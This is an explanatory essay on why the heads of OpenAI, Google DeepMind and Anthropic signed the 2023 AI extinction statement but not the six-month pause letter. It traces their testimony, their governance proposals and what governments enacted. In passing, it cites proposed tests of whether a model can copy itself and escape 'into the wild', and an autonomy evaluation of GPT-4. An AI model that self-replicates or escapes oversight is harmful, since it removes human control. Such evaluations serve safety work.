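# Why AI lab leaders signed the 2023 extinction statement but not the pause letter

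## What did the pause letter and the extinction statement ask for, and who signed them?

In an open letter dated 22 March 2023, "Pause Giant AI Experiments" (the pause letter), the nonprofit Future of Life Institute (FLI) called on AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. On 30 May another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), published the extinction statement, a single sentence that put the risk of human extinction from AI in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who ran three of the leading AI companies, signed the extinction statement but not the pause letter.

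Altman was chief executive of OpenAI, which made the chatbot ChatGPT and the language model GPT-4. Hassabis ran Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, which was still called DeepMind when the pause letter came out. Amodei headed Anthropic, a startup that Fortune (2023) said was created by researchers who had broken away from OpenAI.

OpenAI had released GPT-4 about a week before the date on the letter, and Semafor counted Microsoft's Bing Chat and Google's Bard among the other recent launches. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported that rivals had rushed to release similar products since ChatGPT came out the previous year. A ban on training anything stronger than GPT-4 would therefore have applied to each leading lab's next scheduled model and to almost no other developers.

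### The pause letter

Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote the pause letter. They consulted Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning at the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and the heads of several AI nonprofits. The other signatories first saw the letter when FLI asked them to sign, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023).

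In the first half of *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute (FLI) argued for a pause. It wrote that AI labs were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody, including their creators, could understand or reliably control. It asked about machine-made propaganda, the automation of jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace humans, and the loss of control of civilisation, and answered that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". In a footnote, it cited press interviews with Altman and Hassabis as evidence that the top labs themselves acknowledged the risks. FLI then said that developers should build powerful systems only once they have good grounds for confidence that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable, and that these grounds must be stronger when the possible effects are larger.

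FLI quoted OpenAI to argue from that rule to an immediate halt. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which OpenAI posted in February 2023, discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems generally smarter than humans. It says that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before starting to train new systems, and for the most advanced developers to accept limits on "the rate of growth of compute" (the amount of calculation) used for new models. FLI reproduced the sentence and replied, "We agree. That point is now."

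The quotation is accurate and consistent with its context. In the same paragraph, OpenAI supported independent audits before releasing new systems. It also wanted public standards for when a developer should stop a training run (the computation that produces a model), and thought major governments should have insight into runs above a certain scale. Later in the post, it said that developers coordinating to slow down "at critical junctures" would probably matter.

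Still, "we agree" implied more agreement than there was. OpenAI had set no date, and it had written about limiting how fast models grew, whereas FLI wanted the largest models to stop growing. In the near term, OpenAI planned to release successively more powerful systems and learn from their use in the world, because it thought a gradual transition was safer than a sudden one. Someone at OpenAI could agree with all of the February post and still think that the point it described had not yet arrived.

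FLI's central demand was that "all AI labs" immediately pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. It said the pause should be "public and verifiable" and include all key actors. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, governments should impose a moratorium.

The letter does not define "more powerful than GPT-4", and anyone trying to comply could not measure the capability of a model that did not exist yet. In an FAQ published on 31 March, the Future of Life Institute proposed using total training computation as a proxy, so that a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold, but it gave no number. The FAQ excluded other AI research and the use of systems already on the market. The letter similarly calls for a step back from the race to ever-larger models rather than a general halt to AI development.

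During the pause, labs and independent experts were to jointly write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit and oversee. The protocols should ensure that any system following them is safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard of proof in criminal trials. It is unclear from the text whether labs could resume training after six months without having met that standard. FLI conceded in the FAQ that its wider programme would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months".

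That wider programme was a list of things for AI developers to work on with policymakers:

- new regulatory authorities dedicated to AI
- oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
- watermarking and provenance systems, to tell real material from synthetic and to trace leaked models
- auditing and certification
- liability for harm that AI causes
- public funding for technical safety research
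- institutions to cope with the economic and political disruption, especially to democracy

The pause letter's demands differ in who can carry them out. Only a legislature can create a regulator or a liability rule. Safety protocols need several labs and outside auditors. The halt is the only demand that a single chief executive could have ordered immediately.

### The extinction statement

The extinction statement is a single 22-word sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

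The extinction statement lacks nearly all the specifics of the pause letter's demand. It doesn't give any lab, government or international body the job of "mitigating" the risk. It specifies no action, no deadline, and no level of capability or computation at which anything should happen. It gives a judgement about how seriously the world should take the risk of extinction, but no estimate of how likely extinction is. Someone who wanted a permanent ban on advanced AI could sign it, and so could someone who thought the best protection was for a careful company to build advanced AI first. The statement also covers a narrower range of harms, leaving out propaganda and job losses, which are both prominent in the pause letter.

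The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) deliberately kept its *Statement on AI Risk* short. In the preamble, it explained that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that a succinct statement should overcome this and "open up discussion". CAIS also wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts shared the concern, so that each would know the others did. *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement on an online forum, expressed the hope of moving the subject further into the Overton window, the range of ideas that people can put forward in public without looking unreasonable.

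Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, told the New York Times that the statement was meant to unite experts who might disagree about the particular risks or the remedies. CAIS had not wanted to promote "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*). He gave Fortune a second reason for keeping the statement short, which was that "people might object to small details" in a longer text (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*). The statement proposed no policies, but Hendrycks said he hoped it would inspire further thought about measures that could reduce the risks.

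Signing the extinction statement did not mean endorsing the policies that CAIS and Altman proposed elsewhere. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Hendrycks called for guardrails, new institutions, and the same level of effort that the world had put into nuclear risk. A week later, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* backed legal liability for AI developers, which was also one of FLI's demands. Altman had published regulatory proposals with two OpenAI colleagues the week before the statement.

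### Who signed which text

The early lists of signatories to the pause letter are unreliable. Pranksters added names before FLI had finished checking them, and Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess* found Altman, the Chinese president Xi Jinping and Meta's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun among those impersonated. In *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, FLI board member Anthony Aguirre told Gorrell that the signatures of Altman and Bill Gates were fake, and that FLI had removed them and tightened its vetting. Altman's name then appeared again. FLI stopped displaying new signatures while it caught up, and later blamed the problem on someone sharing the embargoed letter on social media.

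Altman and Gates did not sign the pause letter, but their names were forged on it, and anyone who saw a screenshot from its first days could reasonably have believed that Altman had signed. According to Vice, no one else from OpenAI had signed either. CAIS avoided forgeries on the extinction statement by confirming each signature by email or personal contact. Both Altman and Gates signed that statement.

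The table below is based on FLI's cleaned-up May 2023 list of prominent signatories, the long list on CAIS's website, and press reports from the time.

| Name | Position in spring 2023 | Pause letter | Extinction statement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive, OpenAI | No (forgery removed) | Yes |
| Demis Hassabis | Chief executive, Google DeepMind | No | Yes |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive, Anthropic | No | Yes |
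| Elon Musk | Chief executive, Tesla, SpaceX and Twitter | Yes | No |
| Emad Mostaque | Chief executive, Stability AI | Yes | Yes |
| Yoshua Bengio | Scientific director, Mila | Yes | Yes |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Emeritus professor, Toronto; left Google that spring | No | Yes |
| Sundar Pichai | Chief executive, Google and Alphabet | No | No |
| Yann LeCun | Chief AI scientist, Meta | No (forgery removed) | No |
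| Victoria Krakovna, Zachary Kenton, Ramana Kumar | Research scientists, DeepMind | Yes | Yes |

Most of the prominent people behind the pause letter, including Bengio, Russell, Aguirre, FLI's president Max Tegmark, and its co-founder Jaan Tallinn, also signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. Musk was the notable exception. Senior people at the labs signed the statement too, including OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and its chief technology officer Mira Murati, several co-founders of Anthropic, and DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg. Roose noted that the pause letter had few signatures from the leading labs.

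Some employees of leading labs did sign the pause letter. Krakovna, Kenton and Kumar all worked for Hassabis, and the pause they called for would have applied to their own employer. (Krakovna also co-founded FLI, so her signature is the least surprising.) Their signatures show that a person inside a leading lab could support the letter in public. They are weaker evidence of what Hassabis could do, because a research scientist who signs is expressing an opinion about training runs that the chief executive can stop.

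Mostaque, the chief executive of Stability AI, signed both, which makes him the closest thing to a counterexample. His support for the pause letter was half-hearted. He tweeted that he did not think a six-month pause was "the best idea", though he also held, as Semafor reported, that the current speed of the race was not safe. Stability AI was best known for the image generator Stable Diffusion, so a halt to models beyond GPT-4 would probably have hurt it much less than OpenAI.

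Google CEO Sundar Pichai would not commit to a pause (Mollman, 2023, *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development after experts warn*). He did not sign the extinction statement either, but James Manyika, one of his senior vice-presidents, did. No leader from Meta signed the statement, which CAIS pointed out in its press release.

The pause letter has far more signatures than the extinction statement. It had about 1,100 at launch, more than 1,800 by 31 March and 27,565 on 5 May 2023. The counter on the Future of Life Institute (FLI) website stood at 31,810 in August 2026. The extinction statement opened with just over 350. The totals are hard to compare because FLI counted everybody who signed, while Roose described the 350 as executives, researchers and engineers working in AI.

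### What a signature committed a lab to

Most of those 31,810 people, in signing the pause letter, were urging others to act, including Altman, Hassabis and Amodei. Gorrell noticed at once that Altman's forged signature made him appear to be telling his own company to stop training its rumoured next model.

The pause letter asked every lab to stop immediately, without making this conditional on what other labs did. A chief executive who signed and kept training a model beyond GPT-4 would have had to explain himself within days. Signing still might not have been a firm commitment, because the letter had no legal force and FLI wanted a pause that included all key actors, so a lab leader might have said that his company would stop when the others did. The extinction statement did not ask labs to stop training, so any of the three could have signed it on 30 May and started a larger training run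 the next morning without contradicting it.

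## What reasons did Altman, Hassabis and Amodei give for their choices?

The day after the pause letter became news, Meyer (2023) noted in *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, which would have had to stop training, had barely responded. Altman gave his reasons within weeks and repeated them under oath in the Senate. Hassabis's fullest explanation appeared in a biography three years later. Amodei does not seem to have publicly explained his choice in 2023, so one can only infer his reasons from what he and Anthropic said around that time.

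### Altman's objections

On 13 April 2023, Lex Fridman, a podcaster and AI researcher, asked Altman about the pause letter during Altman's video appearance at an MIT event. "There's parts of the thrust that I really agree with," Altman said, according to Business Insider, and he thought safety standards had to rise as models became more capable. But he also said the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). He found it "sort of silly" that an earlier version had claimed OpenAI was training GPT-5. "We are not, and won't for some time," he said, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Says There's No Chat GPT-5 to Worry About…Yet*.

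Altman was right that the letter was vague, but the vagueness was fixable, and he knew roughly how to fix it. FLI had since suggested a compute threshold. A month later, Senator Jon Ossoff asked Altman which systems a licensing law should cover. Altman said the easiest line to draw would be an amount of compute, though he would prefer to define it by what a model can do, such as helping to create new biological agents (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*).

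To set the pause threshold at GPT-4's level, people outside OpenAI would have needed to know how much compute GPT-4 had taken. Gizmodo pointed out that OpenAI had left that figure out of its technical report, citing competition and safety.

The extinction statement is no more precise than the pause letter, as Meyer remarked when Altman signed the statement. A lack of nuance therefore can't be the whole reason Altman signed the statement but not the letter. That lack matters more in the letter, though, because a lab would have had to act on the letter.

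Altman also complained at MIT that OpenAI was doing things "on top of GPT-4" that raised safety issues FLI had left out. This was a fair point, because FLI's proposed halt covered only new training runs. It would not have affected the plug-in OpenAI released in late March that let GPT-4 browse the web. Nor would it have affected Auto-GPT, a program that outside developers built a few weeks after OpenAI introduced plug-ins, which gave AI systems access to the internet and to source code. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had signed the letter, later told the Senate that Auto-GPT frightened him. But these omissions are a reason to ask for more than FLI did, and Altman's own company had released the plug-ins.

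Altman gave a fuller answer on 16 May, when Senator Josh Hawley asked witnesses at a subcommittee hearing whether the pause letter's signatories were right and whether developers should pause for six months. Altman said that OpenAI had waited more than six months after training GPT-4 before releasing it, and that it was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months. But he thought "the frame of the letter is wrong" and that the important things were audits, red teaming (getting people to attack a model in order to find its faults), and safety standards that a model has to pass before training. He did not want a "calendar clock pause", and asked whether labs that paused for six months would then pause for another six. (The rush transcript that Hendrix published puts Altman's reply under Hawley's name.)

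FLI's shared safety protocols partly addressed Altman's objection, but FLI had not made clear what would happen if the protocols weren't ready in time, so the objection holds.

A pause that ends when a model passes a test has a natural end point, unlike one that ends on a set date. The weakness of Altman's alternative was that no law set such standards in May 2023, so labs could keep training while someone wrote them. Hawley asked another witness, IBM's Christina Montgomery, whether a pause would help develop the protocols. She replied that she wasn't sure how practical a pause would be.

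Altman told Hawley he expected OpenAI would at some point find something it didn't understand and would really need to pause. He said the company had not yet seen anything that made training the next model look dangerous in itself.

### What a promise from OpenAI would have added

By Altman's own account, OpenAI had no GPT-5 training run for the proposed pause to stop. A six-month pause starting on the date of the letter would have ended on 22 September 2023, and his statement to the Senate covered the period up to mid-November. In June he was still saying that GPT-5 was not close, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023).

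Altman's denials fell short of the "public and verifiable" pause that FLI had asked for. OpenAI could have no plans to train a model and still decide to train it later, and outsiders had only Altman's word about its plans. His denials also covered only GPT-5, while FLI wanted a pause on training any model stronger than GPT-4, so OpenAI could have trained such a model under another name without contradicting him.

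A commitment might have mattered most to OpenAI's competitors. In its FAQ, the Future of Life Institute said it believed the labs would like a pause but might feel competitive pressure to keep training larger models. A public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. Google was then developing Gemini, its next large model. If Google could have checked that OpenAI would not start a larger training run before the autumn, it would have had less reason to hurry.

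The promise would have required little of OpenAI, but Altman's question about "another six" suggests that he expected pressure to extend the pause, which may be one reason he refused. OpenAI would also have accepted that outsiders could tell it when to train. As the leader, it had the most to lose from a halt at GPT-4's level, because every other lab could have kept training until it caught up. But if OpenAI really wasn't going to train GPT-5 in those months, its rivals were going to get that time anyway.

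### Hassabis on who would have stopped

Sebastian Mallaby writes in *The Infinity Machine*, his March 2026 biography of Hassabis, that Hassabis objected to the pause letter "fiercely". The book draws on hundreds of hours of interviews with Hassabis and people who know him, according to the New Statesman (2026).

"I didn't sign because a six-month moratorium doesn't help," Hassabis said. He argued that only the people who signed would have stopped, which was no use because the whole world needed to pause, including China. He also asked who would have monitored the moratorium.

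The first of these objections is partly self-fulfilling. FLI wanted all key actors to take part, and it said that only a very small pool of developers could train such models. Hassabis ran one of those developers. If he, Altman and Amodei had all signed, "just people who signed" would have included much of that pool. Hassabis told Mallaby that he took some comfort from how few leading labs there were, and that "we all know each other". Both conditions would have made a voluntary halt easier to arrange. A lab leader who was afraid of stopping alone could have offered to stop if the others did too.

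The objection about China would be much stronger against a pause of several years than against one of six months. FLI replied that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. It offered no evidence for this, but the logic is reasonable, because a developer that is more than six months behind can't overtake in six months. Many people shared the objection at the time. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the May hearing, warned that "the world won't wait" and that America's adversaries were moving ahead.

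FLI had the least convincing answer on monitoring. It wanted a verifiable pause, and a monitor could have checked compute use, but no public body was responsible for inspecting the labs' training runs. Senator Cory Booker told the hearing there was no enforcement body and that "nobody's pausing". Marcus agreed that a pause wasn't realistic, and said he had signed to call attention to how serious the problems were.

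FLI cited the 1975 Asilomar conference as a precedent. Biologists had halted some experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different organisms) because of possible hazards, and at the conference they and government experts agreed on rules for safer research. This shows that scientists can voluntarily pause their work, but it is weaker evidence that companies racing to sell competing products can do the same.

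Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai, whom Mollman reported as unwilling to commit to a pause, thought a pause could not work effectively without governments. FLI had also addressed this concern by proposing a government moratorium as a fallback, so it was a reason for Pichai not to go first but a weak reason to reject the letter. He did not deny the danger either. When an interviewer asked whether AI could destroy humanity, he said this was within the "spectrum of possibilities" (Fortune, 2023).

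Pichai's position also limited what Hassabis could have promised. When the letter came out in March, Google had another core AI research team outside DeepMind, so Hassabis could have spoken for DeepMind but not for all of Google. In April, Google announced that it would merge the two teams under Hassabis to speed up its work towards AGI, according to *CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'* (Bove, 2023).

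### The hardware overhang

Hassabis also argued that a pause "could actually have made things worse". He asked Mallaby to imagine a ten-year moratorium on AI development during which chips and data centres kept improving. When it ended, a talented programmer in a garage might own a home computer as powerful as today's data centres. The world would then depend on "random actors" instead of a few leading labs that knew each other, and the race between those actors would be even worse.

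This is the hardware overhang argument: hardware improves during the pause but nobody uses it to train stronger models, so progress jumps when the pause ends.

But FLI asked for a pause of six months, not ten years. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, it grows 32-fold in ten years but only about 19% in six months. Even if it doubled every year, six months would add only about 41%, far too little for a home computer to match a data centre.

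Labs could also have built up an overhang during the six months by buying chips and improving their training methods, since FLI exempted other research, and then started bigger runs as soon as the pause ended. Without a pause, though, they would probably have reached those bigger runs at least as early. The overhang argument is therefore a reason to think that the same progress might come more suddenly after a pause, and that more people might be able to afford it after a long one. It isn't a reason to think that AI would end up more capable than if nobody had paused.

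Altman also worried about sudden advances. He told the Senate that building a very powerful system in secret and then "dropping it on the world all at once" would not go well, which was why OpenAI released its models in stages. His question about extending the pause further makes the overhang argument more relevant, because the overhang grows with each extension.

Mallaby agrees with Hassabis that a pause by itself would not have achieved much. As indirect support, he points out that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who thinks superhuman AI would almost certainly kill everyone, also refused to sign. This support is odd because Yudkowsky wanted governments to shut down frontier development outright, while Hassabis thought a longer stop would be worse. They could agree only that six months was too short to help.

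Like Altman, Hassabis was open to pausing later. In March 2022, Hannah Fry asked him on the company's own podcast, *DeepMind*, whether DeepMind had a responsibility to pause at any point. "Potentially," he said, adding that as systems got close to AGI, the best thing might be to stop improving their performance and analyse them in minute detail, with help from the world's best mathematicians. He suggested some signs of getting close, such as a system that comes up with a new scientific theory. Such signs might not appear early enough to leave time for the analysis. In July 2026, he proposed that labs could coordinate a slowdown if tests uncovered major risks, as Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight* reported.

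### Why Hassabis signed the extinction statement

Hassabis told Mallaby that he "thought long and hard" before signing the extinction statement. He would have liked an extra sentence about the benefits of AI, but he signed because he thought credible people should oppose the idea that there was no risk, which he associated with Yann LeCun of Meta. He said nobody knew the probability or timescale of a catastrophe, but the probability was "nonzero". In his view, once well-known scientists had signed, nobody could use LeCun's position to dismiss the need to debate safety, including with governments.

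He published these recollections three years later, while he was still running Google DeepMind. (Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that he stepped down as chief executive in August 2026.) He had an interest in making his decisions look consistent, and the ten-year example may partly reflect later debates about longer bans. His interviews from 2023 are a useful check on his account.

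Hassabis's 2023 interviews support his account of the extinction statement fairly well. In July, the host of the podcast *Decoder* asked him how he could sign it and still compete to win the market. According to the transcript on TechYes, he replied that he didn't think the danger was likely and didn't know the timescale, but that people should consider it before it arrived. In October, he told the Guardian that he was not in the "nothing to see here" camp and favoured "a middle way", according to Magzter's *The great debate*. He used almost the same words about LeCun when he spoke to Mallaby. His worry about China also resembles what he said in the July interview, where he hoped for international safeguards but doubted whether geopolitical tensions would allow them.

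The July interview also suggests a simpler reason for not pausing in 2023. Hassabis said the extinction statement was "not a question of today's technologies or even the next few years'". If he believed this, he had no reason to think the model after GPT-4 was dangerous. The world could use the next five or ten years to research the risks and develop better tests while the labs kept working.

This fits awkwardly with what he had told Bove in May, that AGI could be "just a few years, maybe within a decade away" and that he saw no reason for progress to slow down. If AGI was that close, there might not be much time for the research he wanted. In a July interview, he called the conflict between competition and safety a "creative tension" and said that Google wanted to be first, and to do it responsibly.

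### What Anthropic's documents suggest about Amodei

The best evidence of Amodei's thinking is "Core Views on AI Safety", which Anthropic published on 8 March 2023, two weeks before the date on the pause letter. Anthropic said that nobody knew how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe. It argued that if large models turned out to be very dangerous, the world would need compelling evidence of this, which it expected to find only by working with large models. Its co-founder Jared Kaplan also said that year that safety research was "very, very bottlenecked" by access to frontier models.

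Someone who holds this view has a reason to go beyond GPT-4, because the evidence about more dangerous models would come from training them. But it is not a very strong reason to refuse a six-month halt, because researchers could have spent that time studying models up to GPT-4's level, which they understood poorly.

But "Core Views" also warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. It said developers should therefore assume that they may be in a pessimistic scenario unless they have sufficient evidence otherwise. If evidence of danger appears only once the dangerous system exists, a lab that waits for that evidence before stopping may stop too late.

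Amodei has continued to hold that drastic action should wait for evidence. In his essay "The Adolescence of Technology", he wrote that much more significant action might eventually be warranted, depending on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger". A reader quoted this line in a comment on *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, a piece of fiction about Anthropic halting its work, to explain why the real company would act differently.

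In July 2023, Amodei told the Senate that AI might enable many more people to carry out biological attacks within two or three years, and he asked for a system of testing and auditing. Like Hassabis, he seems to have expected the serious danger to come from later models. In September, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Amodei has described as having an "if-then" structure. If a model passes a certain capability threshold, Anthropic must apply certain safety and security measures, and if those aren't ready, it must pause training more powerful models.

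The policy addresses Altman's question about what happens after a pause, since training can resume once the safeguards are in place. But in 2023 it bound only Anthropic, which wrote the thresholds and ran the tests itself, whereas FLI wanted all the labs to stop and outsiders to be able to check that they had. The policy also can't have been Amodei's reason for not signing in March, because Anthropic published it on 19 September, three days before a six-month pause would have ended.

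## What rules did they ask governments for in 2023, and what did they get?

A policy Anthropic wrote for itself could not bind its competitors. In 2023 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all asked governments for rules that would apply to every frontier developer. Altman asked for the most, at the same Senate hearing where he rejected the pause.

### Altman's proposals to the Senate

In his opening statement on 16 May, Altman suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above some threshold of capabilities. He became more specific when Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three reforms they would make if they were "queen or king for a day". In the transcript that Hendrix published, Altman proposed:

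- a new agency to license "any effort" beyond a set level of capability, with the power to withdraw licences
- safety standards based on tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape "into the wild", which a model must pass before release
- audits by independent experts, who check whether the model meets those standards

Altman was partly asking Congress to require testing that OpenAI had already tried voluntarily. In his written testimony, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023), he said that the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, had done a preliminary evaluation of GPT-4's ability to act autonomously, which is similar to the escape test.

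Altman was inconsistent about when the tests would apply. He told Kennedy that a model should pass them before release, but later told Hawley that it should pass safety standards before training. A test before release does nothing about dangers during training, such as someone stealing the model. A licence for "any effort" could cover training, but Altman didn't explain what a developer would have to show to get one.

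Altman was also unclear about how high the threshold should be. When Senator Mazie Hirono said she couldn't picture a licensing scheme for such a vast technology, he replied that he wanted one for the approach to AGI, which "may take a long time", and not for what models could do at the time. But he told Ossoff that the ability to persuade or manipulate people would be a good threshold, which is a much lower one. He had already told Hawley that this ability was one of his greatest concerns about the models, with an election coming the next year. A regulator who took the persuasion criterion literally might have required a licence for GPT-4.

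Not everyone in the industry agreed with Altman. Montgomery of IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, and when Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether there should be a new agency, she said she didn't think so.

### OpenAI's plan for superintelligence

Six days later, Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published an international version of these ideas in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They defined superintelligence as AI dramatically more capable than even AGI. They thought it conceivable that AI systems would exceed expert skill in most domains within ten years.

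They wanted the leading developers to coordinate, and suggested two ways to do it. Major governments could set up a project that many existing efforts would join. Or the developers could agree to limit the growth of frontier capability "to a certain rate per year", with a new organisation backing the agreement.

The yearly limit was the closest OpenAI came to FLI's demand. It would have slowed the labs without stopping them, so OpenAI could still have trained GPT-5 as long as it wasn't too big a jump. But the post gives no rate and no way to measure capability, so nobody could have told whether a lab had exceeded the limit. Altman had criticised the pause letter for the same kind of vagueness.

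The post also proposes a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material into weapons. The new body would have authority over any AI project above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute. It could require audits, inspect systems, test whether they met safety standards, and restrict how developers deployed and secured them. Companies could begin by following some of these rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then make them law. Altman had told the Senate that such a body was less impractical than it sounded, partly because the US had so much power over the companies that supply AI chips.

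OpenAI proposed that companies and open-source projects should need no licences or audits for models below a "significant capability threshold". It thought the risks of existing systems were "commensurate with other Internet technologies", and it worried that regulating them like dangerous systems would draw attention away from the dangerous ones. On this view, the regime would not have covered GPT-4 or anything else OpenAI was selling.

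OpenAI also argued against trying to stop superintelligence altogether. It said that the cost of building it falls every year and the number of developers is growing, so stopping it would require "something like a global surveillance regime". This is hard to reconcile with the proposal for inspectors. OpenAI thought that tracking compute and energy use gave some hope that inspections could work. But if inspectors can find every large training run to audit it, they can also find it to stop it. Falling costs would eventually let developers train dangerous models on too little compute for inspectors to notice. That is a good objection to a permanent ban, but it applies equally to permanent inspections and hardly at all to a six-month pause.

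### How close this was to FLI's list

Altman and OpenAI asked for many of the governance measures in the pause letter. FLI wanted new regulators, and Altman wanted a licensing agency. Both wanted outside audits. FLI wanted capable systems and large pools of computing power to be tracked, and OpenAI proposed inspectors who would do much the same work. Altman asked for less on provenance. He told Hirono that people should have to label AI-generated images but didn't mention tracing leaked models.

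He was vaguer about the rest of the list. He told Senator Dick Durbin that he didn't yet know the right answer on liability, though he agreed with Graham that companies should have clear responsibility for harm. He didn't include public money for safety research in his answer to Kennedy, although Marcus included it in his. He expected job losses to require "mostly action by government" but proposed no institution to deal with them.

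The main disagreement was about what the labs should do before the rules were in place. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wanted them to stop at GPT-4 while governments and experts worked out the rules. OpenAI wanted to keep training and have the rules apply to later, more powerful systems. By September the two sides even agreed on licensing. In *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), FLI asked for large accumulations of computing resources to be registered, and for developers to prove their systems safe before getting a licence to deploy them. Its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, complained that AI companies acknowledged a potential need for a pause but were "unable or unwilling to say when or even how" it might happen.

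### What Amodei and Hassabis asked for

Amodei testified to the same Senate subcommittee on 25 July, alongside Bengio and Russell. He asked Congress to secure the AI supply chain, from chipmaking equipment to the servers that store finished models. He wanted new models to pass rigorous safety tests before release, including tests by third parties and government national security experts. He also asked for money to develop the science of testing, which he said was in its infancy.

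A compulsory test before release works much like a licence, so Amodei's main request was close to Altman's. As his request for money shows, Congress could not have enforced such a law right away, because nobody yet knew how to write tests that would reliably detect the dangers he described. This is a reason to delay the law, but it also supports FLI's view that labs should wait.

Hassabis asked for international rules that were less binding. In an October interview with the Guardian, shortly before the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, England, he proposed starting with something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses the science for governments. He hoped this would lead to an international research centre for AI safety, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, and perhaps one day to an auditing body like the IAEA. The IPCC can't order anyone to cut emissions,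 so a similar body for AI would not have bound any lab. But the plan's international scope is consistent with his objection that a pause would need the whole world to take part.

### Meetings in Washington and London

The three men had plenty of access to governments. On 4 May, Vice-President Kamala Harris met Altman, Amodei, Pichai and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, at the White House, and President Biden dropped in. Hassabis wasn't there because Pichai represented Google. On 24 May, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis met the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, in Downing Street. A statement issued after the meeting listed existential threats among the risks discussed. CAIS published the extinction statement six days later. In June, Sunak announced that the three labs would give Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research.

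Senators had also met Altman before he testified. At the hearing, Blumenthal thanked him and Montgomery for meeting senators privately and "helping to guide what we're going to do".

### OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels

OpenAI's statements to officials in Brussels are better documented, because TIME obtained records through freedom of information requests. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) describes a meeting with the European Commission in June 2022 and a seven-page white paper that OpenAI sent that September. The EU was then drafting its AI Act, which places strict duties, including transparency, traceability and human oversight, on "high-risk" systems. OpenAI argued that its general-purpose systems, such as GPT-3, should not count as high-risk by default.

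Three parts of the draft moved in OpenAI's direction before the European Parliament approved its version on 14 June 2023:

- Earlier wording suggested that general-purpose systems were inherently high-risk. Parliament replaced this with a shorter list of duties for "foundation models", powerful systems trained on large quantities of data. OpenAI told TIME that it had supported the new category.
- A proposed amendment would have made a system high-risk if its text or images could falsely appear to be human-made. OpenAI recommended scrapping it and relying on labels for AI-generated content. Parliament left the amendment out.
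- The first draft treated education and employment as high-risk areas across the board. OpenAI wanted exceptions for tasks such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions. Legislators added an exemption for systems that merely help people to make decisions.

OpenAI told TIME that it had given its views at policymakers' request and supported the EU's goal of safe AI. The white paper is also consistent with what Altman told the Senate, since OpenAI wanted light rules for its existing systems both times. But the EU was writing a law that would soon apply to OpenAI, while the American licensing agency was only an idea. Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now told Perrigo that OpenAI asked politicians for regulation, but said no when they proposed making OpenAI's own safety measures the legal minimum.

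### What governments did

The table compares the main requests with what governments did in response to the same concerns.

| Request | Result | Binding? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A licensing agency (Altman) | Congress created none. Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and the results of their safety tests | Yes, for reporting, until January 2025. Developers needed no permission |
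| Safety tests and outside audits before release (Altman, Amodei) | Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House in July 2023 that they would do internal and external testing | No |
| Money for the science of testing (Amodei) | Britain and the US set up AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit | No. The institutes can test models but can't block them |
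| A scientific panel (Hassabis) | Countries at Bletchley backed an international scientific report, with Bengio as chair | No |
| An international inspectorate and a yearly limit on capability growth (OpenAI) | Nothing | No |
| Lighter EU rules for general-purpose systems (OpenAI) | The final AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, with stricter ones above 10²⁵ operations | Yes, since August 2025 |

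Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, as Mondaq notes, so the EU rules are the only binding result in the table that remains. They require developers of the largest models to evaluate those models, protect them from theft and report serious incidents, but don't require a licence.

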